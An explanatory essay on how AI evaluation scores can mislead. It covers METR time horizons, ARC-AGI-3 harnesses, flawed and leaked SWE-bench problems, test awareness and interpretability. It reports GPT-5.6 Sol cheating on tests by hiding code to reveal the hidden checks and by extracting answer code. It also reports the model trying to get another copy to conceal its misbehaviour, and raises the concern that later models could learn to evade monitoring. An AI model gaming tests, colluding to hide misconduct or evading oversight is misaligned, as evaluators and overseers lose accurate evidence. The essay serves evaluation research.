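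METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times people on a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

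In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would check its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

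The estimated time horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

An invented example shows why the rule for scoring cheating matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats in four. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30%, so the horizon must be shorter than 16 hours. Counting it as success gives 70%, so the horizon must be longer. Excluding the four attempts gives 50%, which puts the horizon at 16 hours.

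Counting cheating as failure may underestimate what the model could have done without cheating, while counting it as success measures how often the model passes by any means. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating avoids both problems only if the remaining attempts are typical, and it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

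METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other scores OpenAI supplied, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The choice of tasks also matters. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated several models with a revised set of tasks and new testing software. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

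### How much the model can remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made up of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the goal and the rules. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that people needed.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the state of the game, carries out the model's moves and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports the model's results with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long.

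| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Adapter results suggest that much of the model's reasoning in the Standard tests repeated what it had already worked out, so someone who had only the Standard results might overestimate how much reasoning the games require. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had also attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores to repeated reasoning. The official harness discarded that model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it became too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC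 Prize's own tests of Astra support this explanation.

ARC Prize now reports both Standard harness results, to compare models under the same conditions, and Adapter results, to show what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. Firestone's advice on fair comparisons supports using the Adapter when comparing models with people, who could remember their thinking from the previous move.

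Comparing scores from the two harnesses is a mistake, whichever harness is better. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra had used the Adapter harness and Sol the Standard one. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

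SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, and has to change the code to fix the problem. It succeeds if the new code passes tests that the model cannot see.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove unsound problems from an earlier version of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many unsound problems remained. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that an older model had not solved reliably, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests were too narrow, such as one set that required a particular function name the problem description did not mention. Others were too wide, such as tests for three separate faults when the description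 covered only one.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because models often failed them, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the 82 faulty problems (59.4% of the 138) are still about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A system that fixed every bug correctly but failed those 82 problems would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

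OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly when programmers had added it. OpenAI then used another model to question three models about the benchmark. Given little more than a problem's reference number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and its solution. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

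Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but the two errors may not cancel out. A leak helps most where the problem description omits something the tests require, because the model can reproduce the missing detail from the leaked answer. Passing such a problem may be better evidence of memory than of programming skill.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the coding benchmark *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its page of that name. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after finding that about 30% of the problems were broken. The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the problems are sound, models must have passed some of the broken ones. The models may have guessed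 an unstated requirement or remembered the answer, or the tests may have been too weak to detect an incomplete solution.

### When a model recognises the test

A model can sometimes tell from the task or its surroundings that it is being tested, and may then act differently. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This does not establish that the model behaved better because it was being tested. The model also cheated, which suggests that awareness does not always lead to good behaviour.

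The difficulty is greatest when testers want to know whether a model will do something harmful. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring could catch such behaviour. METR might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. This is more plausible given incidents at OpenAI, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

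Ravens that guard their food only when a peephole is open show that behaviour can depend on being observed. Experimenters can open and close the peephole, but they have less control over whether a language model recognises a test, because they may not know which details make the test recognisable.

### What a score is evidence for

When a model passes a set of programming tests, people may conclude that it can solve such problems, that it will keep solving them, that it will also handle unfamiliar work, or that it succeeds because it understands the code. Each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

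A single success shows that a system can do a task, if the scoring is right and the system had no access to the answer. A single failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures at the puzzle games were partly due to the harness. Similarly, the cockatoo Muki failed to open a box although he had already learned to move the bar.

To show that a system *will* do the task under similar conditions, testers need many trials with tasks of the same kind and an unchanged harness, which they can then analyse with ordinary statistics. If a model does nothing harmful in 3,000 independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that it does harm less than about once in 1,000 uses. But if the model recognises 95% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 150 are informative about its behaviour elsewhere, and the tester can conclude only that it does harm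 there less than about once in 50 uses.

Success under *new* conditions is harder to establish, because the tester has to vary the conditions that might matter or know enough about the mechanism to predict their effect. Success can differ widely between tasks, even within one company's research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which covers results up to October 2026, reports that agents working alone succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

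Agents also completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This implies a 50% time horizon of less than four hours for such work, whereas METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours. The methods and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the difference fits Ramez Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, and therefore overestimate how well AI systems do messier work.

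METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve quickly but were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

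To show why a system succeeds, an investigator needs a situation in which the rival explanations predict different results. If a model may have memorised the answer to a question, for example, changing the numbers tests whether it can still solve the problem. A model's written reasoning can suggest what to test, but it is not enough by itself, as Claude's mistaken account of its own arithmetic shows. Astra kept shorthand notes on positions, rules and plans in the puzzle games. An experimenter could alter one of these notes and see whether the next moves changed to match. If they did not, the notes would be poor evidence of how the model chose its moves.

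### Tests modelled on the study of behaviour

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should study AI agents as they study animals and people, by observing what they do and changing their surroundings. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions in an environment such as a website. In their view, success rates are still useful when they reveal the property a researcher cares about, but they often do not.

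One of their examples is an agent that has to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests. Suppose the program should remove minus signs, and the tests check that it turns −3 into 3 and leaves 5 unchanged. One agent writes a special rule for −3, while another writes a rule for all negative numbers. Both pass the tests, but reading the agents' changes to the code would reveal the difference, and so would a new test with −7.

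Cherep and colleagues define such a test formally. Let *M* be an agent's score and φ some property that matters, such as its strategy. If agents *A* and *B* have the same score but different strategies, then:

*M*(*A*) = *M*(*B*), but φ(*A*) ≠ φ(*B*)

The score therefore does not identify the strategy. A behavioural test adds a measure *T*, taken from the agents' sequences of actions, such that:

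if φ(*A*) ≠ φ(*B*), then *T*(*A*) ≠ *T*(*B*)

This is the identifiability problem again, with *T* as an additional output. The definition requires *T* to differ whenever the strategies differ, but *T* may also differ when the strategies are the same. For instance, two agents with the same strategy might edit a program in different orders, so a difference in *T* is not enough to show that the strategies differ.

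Disturbing a system during a test can reveal differences that the usual benchmarks miss. Cherep and colleagues describe earlier work on robot movement that compared controllers that had learned to use a robot's sensors with a much simpler one that ignored them and produced a fixed rhythm. The simple controller was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers performed much worse, while the simple one kept working.

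Cherep and colleagues have applied the same approach to shopping agents. They wrote software that intercepts a web page before the agent sees it and changes one thing at a time, such as a price or a customer rating. Because the rest of the page stayed the same, they could attribute a different choice to that change, which they could not have done from a record of completed purchases. The agents were far more sensitive than people to every kind of change tested.

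Cherep and colleagues mostly propose a research programme, and acknowledge that parts of it do not yet work well. For example, people can read a sequence of actions and describe the agent as cautious, but this is slow and subjective, and automatic methods may be unreliable. Realistic environments are hard to control, while simple ones may leave out what matters. A model might also recognise an altered web page as a test.

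By definition, *T* depends only on actions, so it also cannot distinguish mechanisms that produce the same actions in every situation, such as the two networks that draw the same skull.

### Several explanations for one network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal activity to work out how it produces its outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that behavioural safety measures can fail against a model that behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. Internal evidence might expose such a model even if its outputs did not. Barez and colleagues do not claim that current methods can do this reliably, and they list false confidence in a partial or mistaken explanation among the field's risks.

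In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues investigated whether the usual standards for explaining how a network works lead to a single explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. One common approach is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret it. Another is to start with a procedure the network might be using and look for internal activity that matches it. Neither approach gave a unique explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit had several interpretations, and different procedures matched the same network.

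An invented network with two internal units shows how this can happen. It should answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The first unit adds the inputs. The second is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is the first unit minus twice the second, and anything above ½ counts as yes.

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
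| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

On a logical interpretation, the first unit signals "at least one" and the second "both", and the network outputs yes if the first is true and the second is not. On an arithmetical interpretation, the network adds in binary. The first unit holds the total, the second holds the carry digit, and the output is the digit left over.

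Researchers often test an interpretation by copying a unit's value from one run into another. Suppose both inputs are 1 and the experimenter sets the second unit to 0. The output becomes 2, which counts as yes. The logical interpretation predicts this answer because "at least one" is true and "both" is now false. The arithmetical one also predicts it, because 2 − 0 = 2. Both interpretations predict the same answer for every swap of this kind, although they differ on what the first unit represents.

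Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique, as long as it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. An engineer could use either interpretation to make the small network answer no. This argument is weaker when engineers want to retrain a network or use it in untested conditions, because explanations that currently agree may then make different predictions.

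Another reply is to set stricter standards. In the example, an experimenter could check the exact output as well as the answer, since the arithmetical interpretation predicts an output of 2 after the swap, while the logical one predicts only a yes. Stricter standards can rule out some explanations this way, but more than one may remain.

Some rival explanations may also be compatible. A computer adds binary digits using logical operations, so the small network could be doing both addition and logic. McCracken and colleagues made a similar argument about the clock and pizza methods. It is also uncertain how far results from tiny networks apply to large language models. A large model performs many tasks, which gives researchers more behaviour to test an explanation against, but it has too many possible circuits to list.

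These results weaken the claim that looking inside a network settles how it works, but internal evidence can still rule out mechanisms that fit the outputs perfectly. For example, finding a table of stored answers would rule out other mechanisms that produce the same outputs. Cherep and colleagues see behavioural testing and interpretability research as complementary, with researchers using the first to find a pattern and the second to work out what produces it.

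### Which parts of the biological critique carry over

A neural network is in some ways much easier to study than an animal. Stem cell researchers cannot examine a marrow cell after testing it, but someone with access to a network can test one copy and examine an identical one. Using identical copies also avoids averaging results across individuals with different circuits, as in studies of crabs, provided that everyone tests the same version of the model.

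Researchers can also return a network to an earlier state, change one internal value and run it again with everything else unchanged. They can record every value as the network runs, whereas physiologists usually see only part of a nervous system. The biological critique is therefore much weaker where it depends on missing measurements. Part of it still applies, because complete measurements do not guarantee an explanation. In the processor study, Jonas and Kording could record every transistor and still did not discover how the chip worked.

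These advantages depend on access. OpenAI let METR see GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, but METR says that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring would require deep access to the company's internal systems. Most other people can study a commercial model only through its inputs and outputs.

Degeneracy, in which different mechanisms produce the same behaviour, applies as fully to artificial neurons as to ion channels. Behavioural tests of AI systems also need controls, as tests of animals do. Pfungst tested the horse Hans with questions whose answers the questioner did not know, and AI researchers similarly need problems whose answers were not available during training. OpenAI recommends having experts write new problems privately instead of taking them from public sources.

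Developers use test results to improve their next model, so later models may be fitted to the tests. Biologists seldom face this difficulty. The side-blotched lizards, for example, had not evolved to perform well in tests with an infrared camera. Cherep and colleagues suggest using what a behavioural test reveals as a training signal. This could correct a fault, but it could also teach the model to pass that test, so they recommend checking the result on new data.

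A language model shares no ancestry with people, and this affects which explanations of its performance researchers should consider. The most plausible alternatives to a humanlike method often come from how developers trained and tested the model. It may have memorised the answer, learned a cue that usually accompanies it, or exploited a weakness in the scoring.
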